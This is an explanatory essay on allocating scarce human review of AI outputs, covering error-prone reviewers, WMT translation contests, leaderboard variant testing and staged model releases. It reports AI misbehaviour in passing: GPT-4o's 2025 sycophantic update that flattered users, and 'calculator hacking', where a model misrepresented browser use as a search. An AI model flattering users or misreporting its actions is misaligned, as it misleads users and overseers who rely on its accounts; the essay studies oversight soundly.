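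Better estimates of risk are still valuable, particularly for errors that models make on their own. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to select answers to financial questions for review. One method applied a small classifier to the model's internal activity. With 20% of answers reviewed, it caught more errors than the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, by 7.5 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. For a third model, Llama, it only matched the signals available from the model's outputs.

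### When a review would change the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a reviewer may know something the model doesn't, but that this knowledge has no practical value if the organization would make the same decision without it.

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a chest X-ray shows disease. A radiologist would report disease in a third of such cases, raising the chance to 70%, and no disease in the rest, lowering it to 10%. Whether to ask the radiologist depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

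- If a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the doctor should treat when the chance is above 50%. Without a review, the patient goes untreated. A report of disease would change that, so the review is useful.
- If a missed disease is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/6, or about 17%. Without a review, the patient gets treatment, and a report of no disease would prevent it. The review is again useful.
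- If an unnecessary treatment is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%. Neither report can push the chance that high, so the review is worthless, however much it improves the prediction.

Shah and colleagues call the expected gain from changing the decision *boundary regret*. They estimated it using 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had already read for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the truth. They compared boundary regret with several other ways to choose cases for review. The main alternative was to pick cases in which the model's estimate was close to the treatment threshold. The table shows the average gain per case over no review for three of the methods when radiologists review 20% of the cases. With unequal costs, the less important kind of correct decision is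 worth 1 point and the more important kind 5.

| Which mistake is worse | Threshold | Boundary regret | Closest to threshold | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1/2 | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| Missed disease, five times | 1/6 | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.109 |
| Unnecessary treatment, five times | 5/6 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0006 |

When both errors counted equally, the method beat ranking by closeness to the threshold in 22 of the 25 pairs and lost in one. When missed disease counted more, the two methods tied in most pairs. In the last setting, the method had no systematic advantage, and even a ranking made with hindsight would have gained only 0.0072. The model rarely gave estimates near 5/6, and according to the estimates, no reading would have changed any decision in 18 of the 25 pairs.

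The gain in the first row is also partly due to a weak model. A gain of 0.164 means about 16 more correct decisions per 100 X-rays from only 20 reviews, so the model's own decisions must often have been wrong. Treating other radiologists' readings as the correct answers probably also favors the reviewers, who may make the same mistakes.

The method requires someone to specify how bad each type of error is, and a mistake there can make the results considerably worse. When missed disease was five times as bad but the ranking weighted errors equally, it selected an entirely different 20% of cases than the correct weighting would have. Average utility was 0.89 instead of 0.96.

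### Reviewers miss errors and get tired

A good ranking only helps if the reviewer notices the error. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

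Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in live pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them. But a doctor can improve a draft's wording and still miss a wrong dose. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI-written medical notes in real use have measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors.

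The product ads provide some evidence from real reviewers. Five staff members reviewed 120 ads with an AI checker's findings on screen. Two reviewers, one of them new to the ads, later checked 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. A majority of the five had marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while the two who couldn't see the findings marked it as wrong in 26% on average.

The reviewer who had seen the ads before also seemed to tire. Without the AI findings, this person marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in those three groups, so the last ads probably didn't have fewer scenes to mark than the first. These figures come from one person, and Agarwaal and colleagues describe the analysis as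 exploratory.

Showing reviewers the AI's findings is only a partial remedy, because some of the extra marks may be wrong. On a separate set of scenes that people had labeled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. Reviewers of the ads accepted 75% of its findings about the product. The ads probably contained more defects, which may explain the difference, but nobody knows how often the reviewers were just agreeing with the AI.

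A larger field study suggests that scrutiny also declines over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the change. However, Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. If the AI agents had improved, approving more of their code and commenting less would have been reasonable.

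Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model to work out when less checking is reasonable. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and an error that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above

5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

If the true error rate is 5%, the best plan is to check each draft for about 9 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% will not check drafts. Skipping the check appears to save about 9 minutes per draft, but undetected errors turn that saving into an average loss of about 16 minutes.

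Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their actual error rate, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, also found that those with more trust in AI checked its drafts less completely. Companies could tell reviewers the measured error rate so they don't have to guess.

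### Dividing 100 reviews among three models

Suppose a company is testing three candidate models on different tasks and can review 100 answers a day. A harm of 1 is the damage from one minor error.

| Model | Answers per day | Error rate | Harm per error | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | 300 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 60 | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |

Without review, the expected harm is 20 units a day from A, 30 from B and 30 from C, or 80 in total. We assume for now that reviewers pick at random from each model's answers and stop every error they read.

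To minimize harm, the company should start with the model where each review prevents the most harm. It should review all 60 of C's answers, 40 of B's and none of A's. This prevents 34 units of harm a day.

Estimating the three error rates equally well requires a different split. A rate p estimated from n reviews has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so equal variances require shares proportional to p(1 − p), which gives A 13 reviews, B 57 and C 30. The square-root rule uses the square root of p(1 − p) instead, because it maximizes the precision of the comparison. If "equally well" means the same percentage error relative to each rate, the shares are proportional to (1 − p)/p, and A gets 63 reviews because its errors are the rarest.

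The table compares these plans with a compromise that moves 10 reviews from B to A. The last column gives the standard error of each estimated rate after 30 days, in percentage points.

| Plan | Reviews of A, B, C | Harm prevented per day | Standard error for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most harm | 0, 40, 60 | 34 | none, 0.9, 0.5 |
| Equal error in percentage points | 13, 57, 30 | 21 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
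| Equal relative error | 63, 12, 25 | 15 | 0.3, 1.6, 0.8 |
| Compromise | 10, 30, 60 | 33 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.5 |

Requiring equal precision allows at least 13 more units of harm a day. This requirement would make sense if the labels served only to measure accuracy, as in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), but here each review also protects a user. The first plan never checks A, so A's error rate could rise unnoticed. This is the one-sided feedback problem from the border example. The compromise works like a small random floor. It allows less than one extra unit of harm a day and still estimates all three rates to within about a percentage point.

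Missed errors affect both goals. If reviewers catch only a third of each model's errors, as in the physician simulation, the plan that prevents the most harm stays the same but prevents about 11 units instead of 34. The estimated error rates also fall to a third of their true values, so B's appears to be about 3.3%. Reviewing more answers would not correct these estimates. The company would have to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, for example by planting known errors or having a second person check a sample.

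The best plan changes if C's severe errors are also the hardest to stop. Suppose reviewers can stop 90% of B's errors but only 10% of C's. A review of B then prevents 0.09 units of harm and a review of C only 0.05, so all 100 reviews should go to B. That leaves all 30 units of harm from C, so it would probably be better not to release C for that task.

### Deciding which answers can skip review

An organization can also use human reviews to configure an AI system before releasing it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, consider a system in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component can try again. Human experts judge a sample of the answers that pass, and the organization uses their judgments to set the passing score and the number of attempts allowed. After release, answers that pass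 go straight to users, and people handle the remaining tasks.

Suppose the organization will tolerate errors in 5% of released answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 answers would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Finding no errors in 59 answers is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Cho and Sun compare many possible settings at once, so they require stronger evidence for each one.

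In a test on questions about financial reports, the average share of tasks that could skip human review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5% limit. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. The guarantee holds only while the AI system and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a new model version would need new expert judgments.

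Stricter limits require many more reviews. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, reviewers would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need 2,995 error-free drafts, which would take 30 days at 100 reviews a day. Even a model with half the permitted error rate would have only about a 22% chance of passing either test.

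## Human judges shared among competing AI models

Nobody relies on the answers AI models give in a contest, so a bad answer wastes only the time the judge spends reading it. Judging these answers doesn't prevent harm, whereas checking a model's answer before a user sees it may. In Colton's formula for excess failures, the term for failures inside the study therefore disappears, leaving only the risk of choosing the wrong model for later users.

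WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs contests of this kind. Companies and universities enter models that translate the same passages, or *items*, and people score the translations. A typical contest for one pair of languages has about 15 models and 570 items, so scoring everything takes roughly 8,500 judgments. Many of these judgments go to models that clearly won't win. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) studies how to shift judgments from weak models to the leaders.

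### Why low regret is the wrong goal

They treat the contest as *best-arm identification*, where the budget is used only to find the best arm and failures along the way carry no penalty. They also want to rank the other leading models correctly. A clinical trial designed for low regret has to move patients away from the worse treatment as soon as it can. In a contest, the only reason to spare judges from bad translations is that their time may be more useful elsewhere.

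Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz proved in 2009 that a rule that keeps regret very low must be slow to identify the best arm, because it rarely tests the others.

Suppose model A gives a good answer 60% of the time and model B 50%. In the long run, a rule with the lowest achievable regret gives B only about 113 more judgments each time the total grows tenfold. Equal allocation would give B 45,000 more as the total rose from 10,000 to 100,000. The comparison can't be much more precise than the estimate for the less tested model, and the chance of naming the wrong winner falls exponentially with the number of judgments of that model. This chance therefore falls exponentially with the total under equal allocation, but only as a power of the total under the low-regret rule.

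In the simulated trial of 654 patients, Thompson sampling also favored the worse arm far more often than an equal split did.

The 2009 result applies to large budgets and doesn't show that equal allocation is best for a contest of ordinary size. With 15 models, equal allocation gives most judgments to models that have no realistic chance of winning. A good rule should give those models few judgments but keep testing the models close to the leader.

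### Four ways to share the judges

*Uniform allocation* gives every model the same number of judgments. *Successive rejects*, which Jean-Yves Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2010, drops the model with the lowest average after each phase and divides the next batch of judgments among the rest.

*Sampling by inverse rank* never drops a model. It chooses the next model to be judged at random, with probability proportional to 1 divided by the model's current rank. The leader is twice as likely to be chosen as the second-ranked model and 15 times as likely as the last of 15.

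The table shows how these three rules would divide 1,500 judgments among 15 models if the current ranking were right throughout. The last column assumes that the best model is 2 points better than the second-best on a 100-point scale, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, and that each judgment uses a different item.

| Rule | Judgments of the best model | Second | Fifth | Last | Chance of ranking the top two correctly |
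|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76% |
| Successive rejects | 264 | 264 | 106 | 36 | 87% |
| Inverse rank | 452 | 226 | 90 | 30 | 89% |

Successive rejects and inverse-rank sampling divide human judgments similarly among the models below first place, but they differ more when early results are misleading. Successive rejects cannot bring back a good model that was dropped after an unlucky start, while inverse-rank sampling can correct the mistake because it has something like a built-in random floor that keeps every model under evaluation.

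The fourth rule, *confusion minimization*, also considers how far apart the models are. It estimates the chance that models a and b are in the right order as

Φ(|difference in averages| / √(σₐ²/nₐ + σ_b²/n_b))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets, σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores and n its number of judgments. For each model, the rule works out how much one more judgment would raise these chances, giving more weight to pairs near the top. It then judges the model with the largest total.

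Suppose every model has 100 judgments with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the leader is 2 points ahead of a rival, one more judgment of the leader makes a correct ordering of the two about 0.05 percentage points more likely. If it is 10 points ahead, the gain is about 80 times smaller because the order is already almost certain. Inverse-rank sampling would keep assigning judgments to a leader 10 points ahead of every rival, while confusion minimization would mostly stop. Confusion minimization also works well when a model enters late, because a new model has few judgments and its rank is very uncertain.

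### Replaying 37 contests

Zouhar and colleagues tested the rules on 37 WMT contests from 2023 to 2025, for which people had already made about 290,000 judgments. Each replay started with five scores for every model, and the rule then determined which model's next score to reveal. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the one based on all the scores, averaging over different budgets and 100 random runs.

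They measured agreement with a weighted version of Kendall's tau. The ordinary version is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted version gives each model a weight of 1/rank², and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two models' weights. Mistakes near the top therefore lower the score far more than mistakes near the bottom. In a contest of 15 models, swapping the best two lowers the score from 1 to 0.29, swapping the second and third lowers it to 0.92, and swapping the last two makes almost no difference.

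| Rule | Agreement weighted toward the top | Unweighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Inverse rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.922 | 0.880 |
| One-step oracle | 0.951 | 0.894 |

The oracle has access to every score in advance and always reveals the one that most improves the weighted agreement. The best practical rules do about as well, but the oracle optimizes only one step at a time, so a method that plans further ahead might beat it.

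The gain from 0.924 to 0.951 is useful but modest, equivalent to putting the top two models in the right order in about four more contests out of every 100. However, all three main adaptive rules do worse than uniform allocation when every pair counts equally. An organizer who wants a fair picture of the whole field should probably allocate judgments uniformly.

The gain can be larger with more models. In artificial contests with 50 models and answers that were either right or wrong, inverse-rank sampling raised weighted agreement from 0.938 to 0.979. When Zouhar and colleagues reversed both the rule and the weights to find the worst models instead of the best, agreement in the real contests rose only from 0.920 to 0.922, so someone screening for the least reliable model should not expect the same benefit.

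Thompson sampling did no better than uniform allocation. That fits the 2009 result, because Thompson sampling was designed to choose good arms and may leave a leader's rivals with few judgments, though Zouhar and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The *upper confidence bound* rule, which was also originally designed to keep regret low, did much better. It picks the model with the highest sum of average score and uncertainty bonus. In these replays, the bonus was large enough that the rule kept testing all the models. A model with 300 of the first 4,000 judgments would get a bonus of about 24 points out of 100, far more than the usual gap between good models.

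Inverse-rank sampling also has a theoretical justification. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, if all models' scores are equally variable, sampling each model in proportion to the square root of its weight minimizes the weighted sum of the variances of the estimated scores. Weights of 1/rank² therefore give sampling in proportion to 1/rank. This is the square-root rule again, with importance in place of variance. The weighted sum is only a stand-in for ranking mistakes, however, because it ignores the gaps between models. It is still sensible for organizers to decide how much each place in the ranking matters before they choose how to sample.

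A replay has two limitations as a test of these rules. First, the "true" ranking comes from the same scores that the rules draw on, so every rule reproduces it exactly once the budget covers all the scores. Second, the scores are already fixed, whereas in a live contest, judges who see more and more good translations may become stricter, much as patients or care can change during a trial. Successive rejects seems more vulnerable to this, because judges score weak models' translations only at the start, while inverse-rank sampling spreads those judgments over the whole contest.

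### The same item for every model

Contest organizers can give every model the same item, an advantage that trial designers usually lack. In most trials a patient receives only one treatment, so nobody learns how that patient would have responded to the other. Pairing similar patients helps, but the patients in each pair still differ.

Sharing items helps because some passages are harder than others. Zouhar and colleagues treat each score as the model's quality plus the item's difficulty plus noise. When two models translate the same passage, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. If difficulty accounts for half the variance in the earlier example, using the same 100 items for both models cuts the standard error of their difference from 2.8 points to 2.0. The chance of ranking the top two correctly under uniform allocation rises from 76% to 84%. Getting the same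 precision from different items would take twice as many judgments.

All the models work through one list of items in the same order, so that any two models share as many items as possible. A model with 226 judgments has been judged on the first 226 items, and a model with 452 has been judged on those and the next 226. The organizers can then use a *paired test*, which analyzes the difference between two models on each item they share.

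Pairing also changes which split is best. With shared items, the chance of ranking the top two correctly becomes 95% under successive rejects and 93% under inverse-rank sampling, reversing their order in the table. Under inverse-rank sampling, half of the leader's 452 judgments are on items that the second model hasn't translated, and in this example those judgments don't improve a comparison of the two models' simple averages.

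The order of the list matters too. If easy items come first, a model with few judgments has faced only easy items and looks better than it is. In the replays, an easy-first list lowered weighted agreement under inverse-rank sampling from 0.951 to 0.849, below the agreement under uniform allocation with the same list.

A simple model of difficulty can largely correct this. Suppose A scores 90 on an easy item and 60 on a hard one, and B scores 88 on the easy item but hasn't translated the hard one. Their averages are 75 and 88, which makes B look far better. But B was 2 points behind on the item they share, so its predicted score on the hard item is 58 and its corrected average is 73. With this correction, agreement for the easy-first list recovered to 0.903.

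It is better to put the hard items first, allowing for how long each takes to judge. With this order and the correction, inverse-rank sampling reached 0.962. The better list alone raised uniform allocation from 0.924 to 0.942. Choosing good items gave about two thirds of the benefit of choosing which models to judge, and organizers can choose items without treating the entrants unequally.

### The 2026 contest

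WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every team's main entry in its 2026 contest, apart from obviously broken systems, and that it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak entries beforehand. In a second notice, WMT (2026) said it would sample weaker systems "less and less" as results came in. According to Zouhar and colleagues, the organizers did use dynamic sampling live, and the conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

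There was good reason to stop relying on automatic scores. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built their contest entry, described in *In the Blind*, by picking among translations from seven families of models. They relied mainly on an automatic metric, MetricX, which rated one specialized translation model highest. Human judges gave the translations picked from that model an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 81 for those picked from Google's Gemini. Across the seven families, the correlation between the metric's ranking and the human one was only 0.07. An organizer who used such a metric to cut entries could easily have eliminated a strong one.

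The published data cover 23 language pairs, 48 systems and 102,060 judgments. The systems were judged on different but overlapping sets of items, so Kanojia and colleagues compared two systems only on items judged for both. They also found that the method of averaging mattered a great deal. Their own entry came 13th of 44 when every passage counted equally and 20th when every document did. Each spoken document was a single passage, so speech counted for more in the second ranking, and their entry was weak on speech. Collecting more judgments cannot settle which ranking is right.

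It is hard to tell how much the dynamic sampling improved the 2026 ranking. In the replays, each rule could be compared with a complete set of scores, but organizers don't collect a complete set when they sample to save judgments. They could check by having judges score every system on a small random set of items and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from dynamic sampling.

In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), judges see several translations of the same passage side by side, hence "contrastive". The study used professional translators as judges and ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations, nine by machine and one by a person. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the average time per translation by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average disagreement between judges also fell, from 20 points to 17. Showing four at once was slightly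 slower than showing three.

In the side-by-side format, a translation gets a slightly lower score when a stronger one is on the screen. Dynamic sampling might make this bias worse for weak models, since it fills more of the screens with strong ones. The effect in the test was too small to matter much for the ranking, but the test did not include dynamic sampling.

### Accurate estimates for many tasks

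Some organizations want a good estimate for every task rather than a winner, and the best allocation for them is different. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compared ways to choose 250 answers from each of 19 systems for human scoring. A method designed to improve the estimates of each system's average picked the best system in 97.21% of replays, compared with 99.07% for simple proportional sampling. A ranking depends on errors in the differences between systems, and more accurate averages don't always make those differences more accurate.

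*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) considers a company that uses AI to predict the answers to many survey questions and pays people to answer some of them, so that it can correct the AI's errors. Suppose the AI predicts that 60% of all customers would say yes to a question. Among the customers who were surveyed, it predicted 62%, but only 55% said yes. The simplest correction subtracts this 7-point error from 60%, which gives an estimate of 53%. A refined version relies less on the AI for questions it predicts badly.

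How many human answers a question needs depends on how much they vary after this correction. Ye and colleagues call that variance A. If w is the importance of the question and c the price of one human answer, the square-root rule gives each question answers in proportion to

√(wA/c)

Nobody knows A in advance, so the company has to learn it from the same answers. The method of Ye and colleagues estimates how much one more answer could plausibly lower each question's variance, multiplies that by w and divides it by c. The question with the largest result gets the next answer. Like Eva at the Greek border, the method scores uncertain options by how useful they could plausibly be, so a question that happened to look easy after a few answers gets tried again.

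In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the weighted sum of the variances was 3.4% above the lowest possible value, compared with 36.4% for uniform allocation. The method matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with up to 22.7% fewer answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5% of the answers.

The real survey questions didn't differ enough for allocation to matter much. A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so with equal weights and prices the hardest question should get about three times as many answers as the easiest, but most questions were closer together than that. Given the spread that Ye and colleagues report, even a company that knew every A in advance would save only around 8% to 10%, compared with about 27% in the simulation. The method achieved much of the possible saving in the simulation and about half of it in the survey.

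The case for uneven allocation can be stronger when questions differ in importance and price as well as difficulty. When Ye and colleagues made one of these factors vary more between questions, uneven allocation reduced error by up to 18% compared with uniform allocation. When all three varied together, the reduction was up to 40%. These scenarios were constructed, but serious and trivial errors may well differ that much in real AI oversight. A company could run a small pilot to estimate the possible saving before giving up the simplicity of an equal split.

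### Prompts as arms

The arms can also be the test prompts. An AI model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one run per prompt can be misleading. Repeating every prompt many times is expensive, especially for long tasks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to decide which prompt to repeat.

Suppose a company wants to know how many prompts its model handles correctly more than half the time. One prompt has 10 correct answers in 10 runs, and another has 5 in 10. With a uniform prior, which Thompson also used, the probability that the model passes the threshold is 99.95% on the first prompt and 50% on the second. The variance of the pass-or-fail outcome is therefore almost zero for the first prompt and 0.25 for the second. The company should run the second prompt next, because another run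 would lower its variance by about 0.013 whatever the result, while another run of the first would barely affect its variance.

Kher and colleagues also tried a version of Thompson sampling in which the reward for choosing an arm is the reduction in uncertainty, so earning rewards and learning largely stop conflicting. With this reward, Thompson sampling can work well for a contest, though it is a poor fit when the reward is a high score.

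The simpler version, which always chose the prompt with the largest expected reduction, needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than an equal split in two tests of AI agents. One test used household tasks in a simulated home, and the other used questions that required a web search. In a comparison of two chat models, the simpler version needed less than half as many runs as an equal split.

Adaptive allocation gave little benefit on 100 harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. As in the survey, it can't save much when the arms are alike. An average or a count may also hide the result that matters most in a safety test. The same framework can estimate the lowest refusal rate on any single prompt, which is closer to what someone trying to misuse the model would look for. Only the testers see the harmful answers in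 such a test, whereas the failures of a model already in use reach its users.

### Public leaderboards

Uneven sampling is riskier when the competitors can influence it. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their places in the resulting ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that the site favored a few large companies. Some developers could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

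Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. A competitor that submits one model gets no such boost. A company that sees more of the visitors' questions and votes has a different advantage, because it can train its next model to do well on that particular site.

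The platform replied that it publishes scores only for publicly released models, that any developer may submit variants, and that it is not unfair to a company if a rival chooses to test more of them. It also disputed some of the paper's figures and its simulations.

The reply is only partly convincing. Choosing the best of several variants is a normal way to develop a product. If the published score uses only votes cast after the choice, the 20 points gained by luck disappear, but if half the votes come from the private test, about 10 points remain. An open invitation to submit variants also helps large companies most, since they can afford to build more of them. Counting only later votes does not remove the advantage of having more data to train on.

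In their paper on sharing judges, Zouhar and colleagues cite this dispute as a warning and call for full transparency when public rankings use adaptive allocation. The WMT contest is less vulnerable to this problem because its sampling depends on the judges' scores and because human judges evaluate only each team's main entry. Kanojia and colleagues submitted seven systems in 2026, but they had to name one as their main entry before seeing any human scores.

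## Releasing a new AI model to real users in stages

When a company releases a new AI model, the model's bad answers reach people who rely on them, much as a bad treatment reaches the patients in a trial. Companies often limit the harm with a *staged release*, in which the new model serves a small share of live traffic and the old one serves the rest. The company increases the new model's share as long as the results look acceptable. If they don't, it *rolls back*, returning everyone to the old model.

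*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats a staged release as a series of randomized experiments, because companies usually pick the users for each stage at random. Some releases follow a fixed timetable regardless of the results. Apple's App Store, for example, can spread an app update over seven days. The downside of going slowly is that users who stay on the old version miss out on any improvement.

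### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared them with users of the old version. Their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product all looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had reacted well.

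The full rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account mentions no preset threshold that would have triggered the rollback.

The small test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger test with the same measures would probably have produced equally good results. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it has since added one.

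The company also expanded the rollout faster than it could notice problems. Keeping the update at 5% of users until Monday would have exposed a twentieth as many people. With fewer users to complain, the company might have discovered the problem later, but total exposure would still have been lower unless the discovery took 20 times as long.

### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the new model answers live requests, but users see only the old model's answers. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company used this method for over 75% of its critical online machine learning applications in 2025. A model that passes then handles a small share of real traffic. The system automatically switches back to the old model if errors, delays or processor load exceed set limits.

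Shadow running uses up none of the failure budget. It also gives both models the same requests, so the difficulty of each request cancels out, as it did when translation models shared items. It reveals crashes, slow responses and sudden changes in the pattern of answers. Wrong answers are harder to find because users don't see the new model's answers and can't complain about them, so somebody has to review them.

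A shadow run can't show how users would have reacted to the new model. Someone who gets a flattering answer may write a different next message, or come to rely on the model over several weeks. Reviewers looking for sycophancy could have found GPT-4o's flattery in a shadow run, but they could not have measured its effect on people. The new model also can't safely repeat actions the old one has already taken, such as booking a flight.

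A method similar to shadow running uses past conversations instead of live ones. OpenAI removes the old model's last response from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the replacements for bad behavior (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

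They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the frequency of one changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. Across several releases, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts on 13 such changes. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the usual test for 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's estimates across all 20 kinds were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

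The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, not from changes in what users asked, so better engineering may fix much of it. OpenAI has since had another AI model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the files and records of earlier tool use. The resulting sessions were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

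### Error budgets

Software engineers have long used a kind of failure budget called an *error budget*. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding each month, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an allowance for failures. The team may release new versions until the allowance runs out. It then stops releasing and works on reliability until the allowance recovers.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a month and has a failure budget of 0.1%, or 10,000 failures. The old version fails on 0.06% of requests, or 6,000 a month, which leaves 4,000 failures for experiments. A new version fails on 0.5% of requests. If it handled all the traffic, it would use up the spare 4,000 in less than three days. If it handled 5% of the traffic, it would use about 2,200 of them in a month.

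An error budget refills, unlike Chitgopekar's cap on failures in a trial. Engineers expect to use it, because a team that never does may be releasing improvements too slowly. This makes sense for failed page loads, which are minor and much alike, but less sense for an AI model, because a simple count of failures gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as advice to take a dangerous drug dose.

An error budget also covers only the failures that the monitoring detects. Uber's automatic limits would catch a model that stopped responding, but probably not one that gave fluent, false answers. Uber acknowledges that text-generating systems also need checks for problems such as made-up facts and policy violations.

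Detecting even a visible change can take many users. An earlier Uber system for releasing app features needed about 18,000 users to establish with 90% confidence that a typical measure had not worsened by more than 3%.

### Spending a budget of 20 failures

Suppose the old model fails once in 100 answers, the new one's failure rate is unknown, and the company will accept at most 20 failures from the new model during its staged release. Reviewers check every answer soon after the user gets it. At each stage, the company wants the new model to give as many answers as possible while keeping the chance of a 21st failure at or below 1%.

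With a uniform prior, a box of balls like Thompson's gives the exact chance of going over budget. If the new model has given n answers with s failures, and the next stage would have m answers, the box holds n + 1 white balls and m black balls. The chance of going over budget is the chance of getting at most s white balls when drawing 21 balls without replacement.

At the start, n and s are both zero, so the box holds one white ball. With 20 black balls, all 21 balls come out, including the white one, so the chance of going over budget is zero. With 21 black balls, the chance of missing the white one is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is too high. The first stage therefore has 20 answers. The table shows the later stages if each model fails about as often as expected.

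| Stage | Answers, if the model fails 1 time in 100 | Failures | Answers, if it fails 1 time in 10 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 96 | 1 | 47 | 5 |
| 3 | 313 | 3 | 48 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 5 | – | – |

The stages grow quickly for the good model but stall for the bad one. The company should roll back the bad model well before the budget runs out, because by the end of the second stage it has 7 failures in 67 answers. A model as good as the old one would have that many failures less than once in 100,000 tries.

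Shadow running could make the first stage much larger. If reviewers had found 5 failures in 500 shadow answers, the same calculation would allow about 670 live answers at once instead of 20. This assumes the model fails equally often in shadow and live use, which may not be true if users behave differently.

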